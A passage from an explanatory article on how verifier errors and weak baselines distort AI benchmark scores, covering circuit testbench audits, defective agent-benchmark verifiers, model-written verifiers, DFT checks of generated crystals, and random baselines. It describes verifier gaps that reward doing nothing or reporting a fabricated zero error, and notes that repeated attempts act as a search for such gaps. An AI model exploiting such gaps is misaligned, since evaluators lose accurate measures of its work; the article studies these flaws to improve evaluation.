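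Some of the 320 missed changes may be harmless, because Bhadra did not remove changes that leave the behaviour the same. The total also depends on the mix of faults, almost half of which made a register keep its old value. But some of the misses are serious. The testbench for an 8-bit adder accepted a version with its sum inverted, and the testbench for a square-wave generator accepted a version with its output inverted.

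Bhadra also built 60 design tasks of his own. Of their 60 testbenches, 46 meet the 95% minimum, though he at first reported that all of them did. He had excluded 72 planted faults by hand because he believed they didn't change the designs' behaviour, but when he ran them, the testbenches rejected 36, so those 36 did change it. His software had also credited the testbenches with catching faults that failed to compile or that a separate check had caught. Before he revised ten of the testbenches to raise their scores, their median was 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74%. RTLLM's tests may therefore be typical of tests that nobody has checked in this way.

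Bhadra keeps the scoring inputs for the 60 tasks private. The public testbench contains only a basic check, and he adds the real test inputs when he scores a design. A model that has memorised the public files therefore can't fit its design to those inputs, but a memorised correct design would still pass. The privacy is incomplete because AI assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI drafted much of the material, including the testbenches, and five of the seven models he tested come from those two companies.

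To make runs reproducible, Bhadra scores every design in one software container with fixed versions of the tools. He runs the planted faults one at a time, because a slow simulation on a busy computer can time out and look like a caught fault. A fault that times out gets one longer run, and a second timeout counts against the testbench. When he repeated the audit on nine RTLLM designs, the results were identical byte for byte. Outsiders can repeat the RTLLM audit, but they can't reproduce the verdicts on his own tasks without the private inputs.

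Reproducible verdicts don't guarantee a fair comparison between models. When Bhadra raised the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, GPT-5 went from 28 solved tasks to 43 and from fifth place to first. Under the old limit it had returned no usable code on 22 tasks. Other conditions also changed between the two runs, but they probably explain little of such a large jump.

Bhadra's verifier may also reject working circuits. Before simulation, a code checker rejects any design that implicitly mixes signals of different widths. This rule accounts for 99 of the 185 failures in the second run. Bhadra defends the rule as common industry practice, but he has not simulated the rejected designs, so nobody knows how many work.

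### From error rates to scores

If s is the share of tasks that a model truly solves, the earlier formula for its expected score is

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

With 10% false acceptances (a) and 5% false rejections (r), the errors affect weak and strong models differently:

| True score | Observed score | Accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 40% | 44% | 86% |
| 80% | 78% | 97% |

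With these error rates, a true score of 40% is measured as 44%, but a true score of 5% is measured as about 14%, nearly three times the true value. A weak model produces many wrong outputs, and the verifier can falsely accept any of them. The verifier overstates every true score below two-thirds and understates every score above it.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

s = (observed − a) / (1 − a − r).

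An observed score of 44% then gives (0.44 − 0.10)/0.85, or 40%. The correction is unreliable for low scores. If a were 14% instead of 10%, an observed score of 14% would mean the model had solved almost nothing.

Many evaluations give a model several attempts and count a task as solved if the verifier accepts any of them. On a task that the model cannot solve, the chance of at least one false acceptance in k independent attempts is

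1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

With a = 10%, this is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. False rejections matter less with more attempts, because a model that can solve the task can submit another correct answer. In practice, the attempts aren't independent. A testbench may have no gap on one task and a wide one on another, so further attempts act as a search for the gaps.

Repeated attempts also can't make accepted outputs more reliable. If a model is right 5% of the time on every task and keeps submitting until the verifier accepts an output, that output is correct only a third of the time, however many attempts it took.

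### Defects in working verifiers

Designers of new benchmarks can easily mistake a verifier's error for a model's. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked models to revive scientific software that no longer ran and to rebuild industrial programs from public specifications. While building and auditing the verifiers for these 23 tasks, they found 28 defects, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused incorrect work to be accepted. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

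Some of the tests required more accuracy than the specification's own method could achieve. In another task, the stored currency figures included a scale factor that the specification didn't define.

The more serious of the two false acceptances was in a task on simulating fluid flow. The specification included exact formulas for the test cases, so a 134-line program could get full marks by evaluating those formulas and reporting an error of zero, without simulating anything. The verifier accepted the reported number instead of calculating the error from the program's output. The strongest models had written real simulations, but Liu and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that the scores proved it.

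Unexpected failures attract more scrutiny than passes, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, so the 24-to-2 split doesn't mean that false rejections are 12 times as common as false acceptances in general.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for both kinds of error by running outputs of known quality through the official verifiers of published benchmarks. The table shows the results for five that use programs as verifiers, counting only tasks that could be tested:

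| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a defect | Defect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | Accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 57 (39%) | Accepts a near-miss, or can't tell a correct run from no action |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 (34%) | Accepts the reference repair with one block of changes removed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 (18%) | Accepts an output that breaks a requirement |
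| TB-Science | 39 | 3 (8%) | Accepts an output that breaks a requirement |

Most of these defects make the verifier too lenient. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the τ²-bench tasks. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam compares only five totals, so it would accept a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

These figures are shares of tasks with at least one known gap, so they can't be used as *a* in the formula. A gap raises a model's score only if the model submits a wrong solution that the gap lets pass. The DeepSWE figure may be somewhat high, since some of the removed blocks could have been unnecessary.

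### Verifiers written by models

Writing verifiers by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask models to do it, including for tasks on which other models will train. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write verifiers for 222 tasks on using software tools, changing records and repairing code. For each task, the model saw what a solver would see and had to write a program that accepts or rejects any solution. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual correct ones and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

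They first dropped 45 of the 267 tasks because the original verifiers were faulty. In 35 of those, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

The models' verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of correct solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong ones. The overall score adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, so a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. GPT-6 Astra's verifier scored highest, accepting 67.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of wrong ones. Under that verifier, a model that solved 40% of tasks would appear to solve 30%.

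Results differed sharply between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In the records that Yin and colleagues examined, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they received. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. Its verifier rejected all nine correct solutions because each used that query.

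The models tested their verifiers, but often with solutions that shared the verifiers' mistaken assumptions. In other cases they submitted a verifier that had never accepted a complete solution, sometimes because they had run out of test runs. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern. Their system for generating verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, though it did better than seven general-purpose coding agents using the same model. The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent evidence that model-written verifiers are too strict.

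### Practical checks

The easiest check is to run the verifier on outputs whose quality is already known. It should accept a correct solution and harmless variations on it, and reject an empty solution and near-misses, such as the correct solution with one step removed. Testing a single correct solution is enough to detect a verifier that rejects everything.

Running a correct design first also catches errors in the test setup. An early version of Bhadra's software could run without its private inputs. When those inputs were missing, every faulty design failed as a result, and the software reported a perfect mutation score. It now stops unless the correct design passes.

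The known solution should come from the method the task prescribes. If the same program produces both the expected answers and the trial solution, the two will agree even when the program is wrong. Liu and colleagues found four unreachable accuracy limits by solving each case as the specification instructed, and recommend working out some expected answers by hand.

Another warning sign is that the verifier rejects an answer several models reached independently. Liu and colleagues found the undefined currency factor this way, after three models produced identical figures. But agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, since they may have learned the same mistake. In one case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the stored value, and the stored value was correct. The program that generated the task had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, while the grading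 code had not. The benchmark was still at fault, but replacing the stored answer would have made it worse.

A second verifier can catch errors that the first misses. If two verifiers each have a = 10% and r = 5% and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept an output lowers false acceptances to 1% and raises false rejections to about 10%. A model with a true pass rate of 5% then scores 5.5%, instead of 14% with one verifier, but a model with a true pass rate of 40% scores 37%.

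In practice, two verifiers often miss the same faults, particularly if one person wrote both from the same reading of the task. For many of his circuits, Bhadra also had formal properties, which are rules that a solver checks over a limited number of clock cycles. These properties caught only four of the 44 faults that his testbenches missed.

A second verifier is more likely to help if it works differently from the first. Young and colleagues compared VerilogEval's testbenches with an equivalence check, in which a solver searches for any input that makes the model's circuit and the reference circuit behave differently. The two methods agreed on 93.6% of verdicts. The researchers inspected the disagreements by hand and found that some testbenches had missed unusual inputs, while the solver had accepted circuits that never set a signal's starting value. The solver also accepts any design in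 which it finds no difference within 60 seconds, so a complicated wrong design could pass because the solver ran out of time.

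## Generated crystal structures checked by physics calculations

Materials scientists score a generative model that designs crystals by calculating whether each design would be stable. The calculation only approximates the physics, whereas a circuit simulator applies the rules of logic exactly, so its mistakes come mainly from inputs that nobody tried. The stability calculation also can't distinguish a new crystal from one copied out of the training data, so novelty needs a separate test. In a 2025 comparison, new crystals made by swapping elements in known compounds were three times as likely to be stable as those from the best of four generative models.

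### What the model produces

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. In table salt, this cell is a cube containing four sodium and four chlorine atoms. A crystal generator outputs the size and shape of the cell and the element and position of each atom in it.

Some generators are language models that write this description as a text file. Others are diffusion models, which start from a random arrangement of atoms and remove the randomness step by step, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model trained on 607,683 stable structures with up to 20 atoms per cell (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025, *A generative model for inorganic materials design*).

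The usual score is the share of outputs that are stable, unique and new. An output is unique if it matches no other output of the same model, and new if it matches nothing in a reference database. A model that produced the same unknown crystal 1,000 times would score high on novelty but low on uniqueness.

### Energy above the hull

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other crystals. Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. A model proposes A₃B, with an energy of −0.45 eV per atom. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of

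(2 × (−1.0) + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom.

On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy crystals and their mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull. A₃B is 0.05 eV per atom above this hull. A strict verifier accepts only structures on or below the existing hull, so it rejects A₃B. Many studies, including Zeni and colleagues', accept structures up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, so they would count A₃B as stable.

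The looser threshold is justified because some real materials are not the most stable arrangement of their atoms. At ordinary pressure, diamond has slightly more energy than graphite but does not noticeably turn into it. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes a useful form of hafnium oxide that a strict verifier would reject because its energy is typically 0.05 eV per atom above that of the most stable form.

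The verdict also depends on which competing crystals are in the database. If somebody adds A₂B at −0.75 eV per atom, the best alternative for the atoms of A₃B becomes A₂B plus one atom of A, which averages −0.56 eV per atom. A₃B is then 0.11 eV per atom above the hull and fails even the looser test. When Zeni and colleagues checked 1,024 MatterGen structures, 13% were below the hull of the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, but only 3% were below the hull of a larger collection. Under the looser threshold, the gap was only three percentage points, with 78% passing against the Materials Project and 75% against the larger collection.

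### Calculating the energy

The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), a method that approximates how the electrons in a material behave. A check has three steps:

1. The program calculates the energy of the proposed structure and the force on each atom.
2. It moves the atoms in the direction of the forces and recalculates, until the forces almost disappear. This is called relaxation.
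3. It compares the final energy with the hull.

With fixed software and settings, the procedure should give the same verdict each time. Stopping the relaxation earlier or later also makes fairly little difference. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, relaxed 80 structures again with a much stricter stopping rule, and no energy changed by more than 0.007 eV. But this shows only that the calculation is close to the converged DFT result, and some materials that chemists have already synthesised look unstable in DFT.

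DFT is too slow to check millions of candidates, so researchers use machine-learned potentials, which are neural networks trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces. One of these, CHGNet, estimates a structure's energy within seconds. Like DFT, it is deterministic, but it adds its own errors to those of DFT.

### Copied crystals pass

A model can produce a stable crystal by copying one from its training data. The physics calculation will correctly accept it, just as SWE-bench's tests accept a memorised repair. Researchers therefore search a database for entries with the same composition and compare the structures with a matching program. The program has to allow small differences in atomic positions, or a slightly shifted copy would count as new.

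Without a novelty test, a model can raise its stability score by copying known structures. About 75% of MatterGen's outputs passed the looser stability threshold and 61% were new, but Szymanski and Bartel report that only about 38% were stable, unique and new. If all three figures describe similar samples and duplicates are rare, about 62% of the new structures were stable, compared with about 95% of the known ones.

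A similar trade-off appears within a single model. FTCP, an older generator, encodes each crystal as a point in an abstract space and creates new ones by sampling near known ones. As Szymanski and Bartel increased the sampling distance, novelty rose from 38% to 95%, while the share of new structures that were stable fell from 2% to zero. The sets at larger distances had only 100 structures each, so the exact rates are uncertain.

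### Two baselines without a generative model

Szymanski and Bartel compared four generative models with two simpler methods:

- **Random enumeration** picks one of 1,783 known structure types and three to five elements at random. It keeps an arrangement only if the elements' usual electric charges can add up to zero. For manganese, iron and sulfur in a structure called spinel, two of the six possible arrangements pass, Mn₂FeS₄ and Fe₂MnS₄.
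- **Ion exchange** takes a stable compound from the Materials Project and replaces one or more of its elements with similar ones, for instance turning CaTiO₃ into SrTiO₃. A statistical model of known crystals determines which replacements are plausible.

The generative models were CrystaLLM (a language model), CDVAE and MatterGen (both diffusion models), and FTCP. The main comparison used versions trained on the same 45,231 structures. Each method ran until it had produced 500 materials that were not in the Materials Project, and DFT calculations then checked all 500. The last column is the share of outputs that were new multiplied by the share of those new materials that were stable.

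| Method | New | New ones on or below the hull | New ones within 0.1 eV | New and on or below the hull, of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random enumeration | 98.6% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 58.4% | 6.7% |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 17.8% | 2.8% |

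Ion exchange had a clear lead at both thresholds. The differences among the other methods are less certain because the counts are small (1.4% of 500 is seven materials, and 3.0% is 15). CDVAE's nine stable materials are too close to the random baseline's seven to count as an improvement. FTCP looks better than random enumeration if only its new materials count, but worse if its copies count as wasted attempts.

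Neither baseline can produce a new type of structure, because both start from known ones. Up to 8.2% of the generative models' new materials had a structure that matched no known type, but none of these was on or below the hull. This is only limited evidence that the models can't produce stable materials with new structure types, because MatterGen produced only 36 candidates, and at its overall rate of 3% there would be a one-in-three chance that none was stable.

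Generative models can also do better when the aim is a material with a particular property. Szymanski and Bartel sought materials with a band gap of about 3 eV. The band gap affects how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light. The generative model FTCP came within 0.5 eV of the target in 61.4% of cases, ion exchange in 37.2% and random enumeration in 11.2%. But only 3.0% of FTCP's materials in this test were stable, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange.

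MatterGen's score here is far below the 38% that its developers reported. The stricter threshold explains only part of the gap, since MatterGen reached only 17.8% at the looser one, though Szymanski and Bartel consider the threshold the main cause. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the smaller training set. Zeni and colleagues found that their full training set raised the share of stable, unique and new structures by 70%, which implies a score of about 22% without it.

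The MatterGen developers' own comparison with element substitution was more favourable to MatterGen. They adapted the model to 27 chosen combinations of elements and used the looser threshold. MatterGen had the highest share of stable, unique and new structures for every type of combination. When they counted only structures on the hull, substitution did about as well or better for combinations of three or four elements. MatterGen did better for combinations of five, using 10,240 samples compared with about 70,000 for substitution.

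### Filtering with a machine-learned potential

Szymanski and Bartel then screened candidates with CHGNet, which takes little compute, and ran DFT on 300 new materials per method that CHGNet had judged stable. Screening raised the success rate of every method. DFT confirmed the stability of 22.4% of the screened materials from FTCP, 17.0% from CrystaLLM, 15.2% from ion exchange and 7.6% from random enumeration. The rates for CDVAE and MatterGen were between 3.8% and 8.8%. Random enumeration with screening therefore had a higher success rate than any of the four generative models without it.

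However, at least three-quarters of the structures CHGNet accepted as stable were not stable according to DFT. Stable structures are rare, so when a structure appears stable, it is often because its energy was underestimated. The error formula used for circuit testbenches also gives a high share of false acceptances when few outputs are correct.

CHGNet's errors also depended on which method generated the structures. Its average error was 0.047 eV per atom for ion exchange but about 0.155 eV for CDVAE and MatterGen, which is larger than the looser threshold of 0.1 eV. Szymanski and Bartel suspect that the diffusion models produce structures unlike those in CHGNet's training data. If so, a benchmark that relies on a potential like CHGNet could be least accurate for the most original models.

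### Larger training sets and newer benchmarks

In Szymanski and Bartel's tests, adding Alexandria, a database of more than 4.5 million calculated structures, to MatterGen's training data raised the share of its new materials that were stable from 3.0% to 5.4%. That is still below the share for ion exchange. Part of the gain could come from copying, because the study defined a new material as one missing from the Materials Project, and structures memorised from Alexandria could therefore count as new.

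*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 generators against a much larger reference database of about 5 million structures. On average, models that produced more stable structures produced fewer new and varied ones, and no model was best at everything. An ion-substitution baseline had 7.5% of its structures on the hull and another 78.9% within 0.1 eV of it, but only 1.4% were new. The larger database probably already contains the results of many earlier substitution searches. Szymanski and Bartel's 72.4% novelty rate for ion exchange therefore depends as much on their reference database as on the method.

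LeMat-GenBench scores structures with three machine-learned potentials instead of new DFT calculations. Each potential estimates the energies of both a structure and its competing phases, so some of its errors cancel. Betala and colleagues found that comparing a potential's estimates with a hull from DFT is less accurate. The spread between the three results gives some idea of the uncertainty, but it would not reveal an error that all three share from training on similar DFT data.

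General-purpose language models can also propose crystals. *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they found on average 96% of the low-energy compounds in a target region of one crystal family, the elpasolites, and beat earlier specialised models. Elpasolites are an established benchmark, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Reuter attributes the result mainly to what the models learned from repeated rounds of prompts and responses, which would make memorised answers less important.

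### Was TaCr₂O₆ new?

Zeni and colleagues also tried to make some of MatterGen's designs. They used it to generate 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target values of bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. Automatic filters for novelty, stability and other requirements left 75, and experts chose four. The team managed to make one of these, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. Its estimated bulk modulus was at most 169 gigapascals, against a target of 200.

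MatterGen's design gave tantalum and chromium separate positions in the crystal, but in the actual sample they were mixed at random over the same positions, which chemists call compositional disorder. Microsoft described the material as novel in its announcement, *MatterGen*, and mentioned the disorder as a caveat.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was a known compound, as he had in a November 2025 talk. In 1971, chemists first reported a tantalum chromium oxide that has equal amounts of the two metals and the same disordered structure as the sample. The database that Zeni and colleagues used to test for novelty includes this compound, and MatterGen's training data contain three ordered versions of it.

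Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray data. MatterGen's formula requires 33% of the metal atoms to be tantalum, and the known compound has 50%. He estimated 43%, which is slightly closer to the known compound. He attributes the difference between his result and the original one to the original analysis's assumption that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible. His figure is also uncertain, because Zeni and colleagues did not describe their instrument in enough detail.

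A referee questioned the formula TaCr₂O₆ before publication, according to the MatterGen paper's *Peer Review File*. The six oxygen atoms have a total charge of −12. If tantalum supplies +5, the two chromium atoms must supply +7, so one needs a charge of +4, which the referee called uncommon. In the known compound, TaCrO₄, tantalum at +5 and chromium at +3 balance the four oxygen atoms.

Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, and they do not seem to have replied publicly since. The closest they came to an answer was earlier, during peer review, when a referee objected that absence from a database does not by itself make a material new. In response, the developers added 117,652 disordered crystals to the database and wrote a matching program that treats two ordered structures as the same if both could represent one disordered crystal. Microsoft called the program an "initial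 solution". It did not match TaCr₂O₆ to the known compound, perhaps because the two contain the metals in different proportions.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported this exact composition, but regards it as another in a known series of mixtures. Gerbrand Ceder was more generous in a similar dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory he co-led. He said in a 2025 news feature in Nature that making a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound typically counts as a success. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a perspective that Ceder co-wrote, still credits MatterGen with the first discovery of a new material by generative AI. It appeared in the same month as Juelsholt's paper, so its authors may not have seen his full analysis.

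Juelsholt has the stronger argument about this compound, because a small change to a known mixture is weak evidence that a model can discover materials, even if the exact composition is new. But his evidence doesn't fully support his broader claim that MatterGen can't distinguish its predictions from its training data. Apart from TaCr₂O₆ and some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already described as probably disordered, he found no published MatterGen prediction that was previously known.

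One of the three candidates the team failed to make was Cr₂MoO₆. During peer review, a referee pointed out that chemists had made a compound with this formula under high pressure in 1978, so the automatic novelty test may have failed to recognize two of the four candidates that reached the laboratory as known compounds.

### Stable in the calculation, but hard to make

Repeating a DFT calculation doesn't reveal its errors, because the same approximations produce the same result. One important source of error is that the calculations usually treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, where ordered structures have an advantage that they can lose at higher temperatures. Google DeepMind's GNoME project, which used machine learning and DFT to search for new crystals, highlighted about 380,000 as stable. Nature reports that a model trained on experimental data predicted that 80% to 84% of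 them would be disordered in reality. If this prediction is roughly right, many of these crystals would not exist in the form that passed the DFT check and could have different properties.

A structure with low energy can still be unstable. Its atoms may be balanced like a ball on a ridge, with no net force on them until a small push moves them into another arrangement. Betala and colleagues warn that structures within 0.1 eV of the hull can have this problem. Researchers can detect it by calculating how the atoms vibrate. *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics* (Osama, 2026) describes a search for magnetic materials in which a model generated 110,000 structures. Of these, 80 became candidates, and four passed both the energy and vibration calculations.

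Extra rules can reject real materials. LeMat-GenBench discards structures whose electric charges do not plausibly balance, but Betala and colleagues allow some tolerance because, they note, many crystals that exist in the laboratory fail such tests.

Even a correct stability prediction does not show how to make the material. The ingredients may react to form something else first, or the crystal may form only under high pressure. When Zeni and colleagues tried to make another of their four candidates, Mn₃NiO₆, they got a different oxide, NiMn₂O₄.

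The company Discovered Materials tests how well language models can find new materials that insulate electrically but conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked computer chips. On its leaderboard, *Material Discovery Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 4.0 new materials per run that passed the calculations, and Claude Opus 5 found 3.4. Across all seven models, only one material had a plausible synthesis route.

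## How to set a fair random baseline

A random baseline is the score of a procedure that uses no model. It shows how much of a model's score could come from luck, a small number of possible answers or a lenient verifier. The baseline depends on how the procedure draws its outputs, because some random methods succeed thousands of times more often than others. For example, random enumeration of crystals drew only from known structure types, and placing atoms at random in a box would have passed far less often.

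### Three ways to place eight queens

The eight-queens puzzle is N-Queens on an ordinary chessboard, with no two queens in the same row, column or diagonal. It has 92 solutions. If a sampler chooses evenly among M possible outputs and S of them are solutions, one try succeeds with probability

p = S / M.

The value of M depends on the sampler:

| Sampler | Possible outputs (M) | Chance per try | Tries for a 50% chance |
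|---|---|---|---|
| Any eight different squares | 64! / (8! × 56!) = 4,426,165,368 | about 2 in 100 million | about 33 million |
| One queen in each row | 8⁸ = 16,777,216 | about 5 in a million | about 126,000 |
| One queen in each row and column | 8! = 40,320 | about 1 in 440 | about 300 |

All three samplers are random, yet the last succeeds about 110,000 times as often as the first.

The answer format often determines which random baseline is appropriate. In the eight queens puzzle, if the prompt asks for eight squares, any eight squares make a well-formed answer. If it asks for eight column numbers, one for each row, the model can't put two queens in the same row, so the baseline should also place one queen per row. It is less clear whether the baseline should also use different columns. The prompt states that rule but the format doesn't enforce it, so a sampler that follows it has already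 done part of the task.

### From one try to many

Each submission of an output to the verifier is a verifier call, and many evaluations allow several per task. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The sampler that places one queen in each row and column has about a 20% chance of solving the puzzle within 100 tries and a 90% chance within 1,000, so a model that needs several hundred tries does no better than random sampling.

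Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. For T tasks with chances p₁ to p_T, the baseline is the average

b = (1/T) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

The formula should be applied to each problem separately and the results then averaged. Averaging the chances first and using the formula once can greatly overstate the baseline. Take nine boards, from 4-by-4 to 12-by-12, and place one queen in each row and column at random. A single try succeeds on 2.0% of the boards on average. Putting 2.0% into the formula for 100 tries gives 87%, but the true average is 37%. The two smallest boards, where one arrangement in 12 works, account for most of the 2.0%. Extra tries on those boards soon add almost nothing, because each board can be solved only once, and the largest boards are still very unlikely to be solved in 100 tries.

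Once b is known, a chance-corrected score places the model between the baseline and a perfect result:

(s − b) / (1 − b),

where s is the model's score. If a model solves 50% of the tasks and the baseline solves 37%, the corrected score is 0.13/0.63, or about 21%. A model that only matches the baseline gets zero, and a worse one gets a negative number. This is the correction for verifier errors from the circuit audit, with the baseline in place of the false acceptance rate and no false rejections.

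The corrected score estimates how many tasks the model solves without luck, but only if luck helps equally on all of them. This isn't true of the nine boards, where the sampler gets most of its 37% from small boards that a capable model would solve anyway. Subtracting the 37% therefore makes a capable model's score too low. Scoring each board size separately would avoid the problem.

For most tasks nobody can count the solutions, and the evaluator has to run the sampler and see how often it passes. This has the advantage of including any false acceptances. But suppose that it never passes in n tries. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a 95% upper limit of about

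3 / n.

A million random placements of queens on any eight squares would probably include no solution. The upper limit on the success rate would then be 3 in a million, about 140 times the true rate.

Such a limit on the sampler's success rate is weak evidence if the model had as many tries as the sampler. After 1,000 failures, the sampler's success rate could still be 0.3%, and at that rate it would succeed within another 1,000 tries about 95% of the time. To show that a sampler has less than a 5% chance of solving a task in k tries, an evaluator needs about 60 × k failures in a row. Running that many tries is feasible for queens problems but takes too much compute for crystals that each need a DFT calculation.

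### What each baseline rules out

A model can score well in several ways without having the ability being tested, and no single baseline covers them all. The baselines below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, starting with the least.

| Baseline | Procedure | Explanation of a high score that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Submit an empty answer or leave everything unchanged | The verifier accepts inaction |
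| Random well-formed output | Draw evenly from everything the format allows | There are few possible answers |
| Common answers | Submit the most frequent answers to similar tasks | The answers are predictable without reading the task |
| Best of several random runs | Repeat a random run and keep the highest total | Somebody tried many settings and reported the best |
| Simple search | Propose outputs and keep or improve the best, with as many verifier calls as the model had | Any search with this verifier would have done as well |

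An agent that does nothing is worth testing as a baseline. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. The designers had included requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The verifier accepted a refusal if the database stayed the same, which also happens when the agent does nothing. An agent that replied with the entire database could pass a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because for those the verifier only checked that the reply contained a stored piece of text.

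An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, three points below an agent that did nothing. This doesn't make it the worse agent, because the do-nothing agent passed only on impossible requests, while GPT-4o may have earned many of its passes on requests that needed an action. The chance-corrected score of −5% would hide that difference. Reporting the impossible and possible requests separately would be more useful, since the do-nothing agent scores zero on the possible ones. The later τ²-bench has the same weakness.

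Guessing common answers is a stronger test when the answers are short. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) tested a baseline that ignored the questions on 128 competition problems from MATH. For every problem, it submitted the most frequent answers from the benchmark's training set, in the same order. They compared it with models that answered each problem up to 1,000 times, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right.

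To avoid depending on the order of a model's answers, they drew N = 1,000 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated the chance that k of the N, chosen at random, would include at least one of them:

1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k).

With ten correct samples in 1,000, this gives about 65% for k = 100.

The list of 1,000 common answers contained the right one for 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B reached 97% with 1,000 samples, so its chance-corrected score was (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 89%. All the Pythia models, an older family with up to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list. Earlier work had reported that a Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of the problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, but that increase may reflect guessing rather than hidden ability. Yona and colleagues checked ten correct answers from the largest Pythia model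 and found wrong reasoning in nine, including one that went from 10 = 4x to x = 5.

Yona and colleagues also tried ten samples from the model followed by 990 common answers, which solved 91% for Llama-3-70B. Corrected for chance, that becomes 67%, which is 22 points lower than when all 1,000 samples come from the model. Their suggestion that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing is therefore a little too strong. The comparison also favours the list of common answers, as they acknowledge, because its 1,000 answers are all different while a model often repeats itself.

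Nobody could list common answers for a construction task such as finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, so the equivalent baseline is to submit a standard textbook example. This baseline always passes the ordinary eight-queens puzzle, since one known solution is enough. Although random placement almost always fails, a benchmark that includes the puzzle in this form measures only recall of a famous answer.

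### The best of several random runs

Researchers often try many prompts or settings on the same tasks and report the best total. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing it with the best of equally many random runs instead of the average one. Let F(c) be the chance that a single random run gets at most c tasks right. All t runs score below c with probability F(c − 1)ᵗ, so the chance that at least one of them reaches c is

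1 − F(c − 1)ᵗ.

Suppose a prompt gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One run of coin flips gets at least 60 right only 2.8% of the time, which looks like decent evidence for the prompt. If the researcher chose it as the best of ten prompts, the fair comparison is the best of ten runs of coin flips, which reaches 60 about 25% of the time. With 200 prompts, the figure is 99.7%.

The effect shrinks quickly as the benchmark grows. On 100 questions, the best of ten random runs gets 57.5% right on average. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 runs for the best one to average the same score.

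Yauney and Mimno chose the best of up to 200 prompts for six language models on 16 small tasks. Of the 255 best results that beat ordinary guessing, 56 (22%) failed to beat the best of the same number of random runs. They deliberately picked a hard setting, with small models compressed to save memory, so fewer results would fail this test with current models. The calculation applies to any model, though, and takes almost no computation.

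The best-of-several-runs baseline is easy to confuse with the formula for k tries. The baseline takes all its answers from the run with the highest total score, while the formula counts the best of k answers to each task. If ten runs answer by coin flip, the best run scores 57.5% on average, but any given question has a 99.9% chance of being answered correctly in at least one run. Evaluators should select the baseline's outputs the same way they select the model's.

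Selection can also mislead an automated search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, examined systems that design scaffolds, programs that combine several language model calls to answer a question. The systems tested dozens of scaffolds on AIME problems and kept the best one. When Gideoni and colleagues reran the winners ten times on the same problems, accuracy was lower than during selection. On a later year's problems, all the winners did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.
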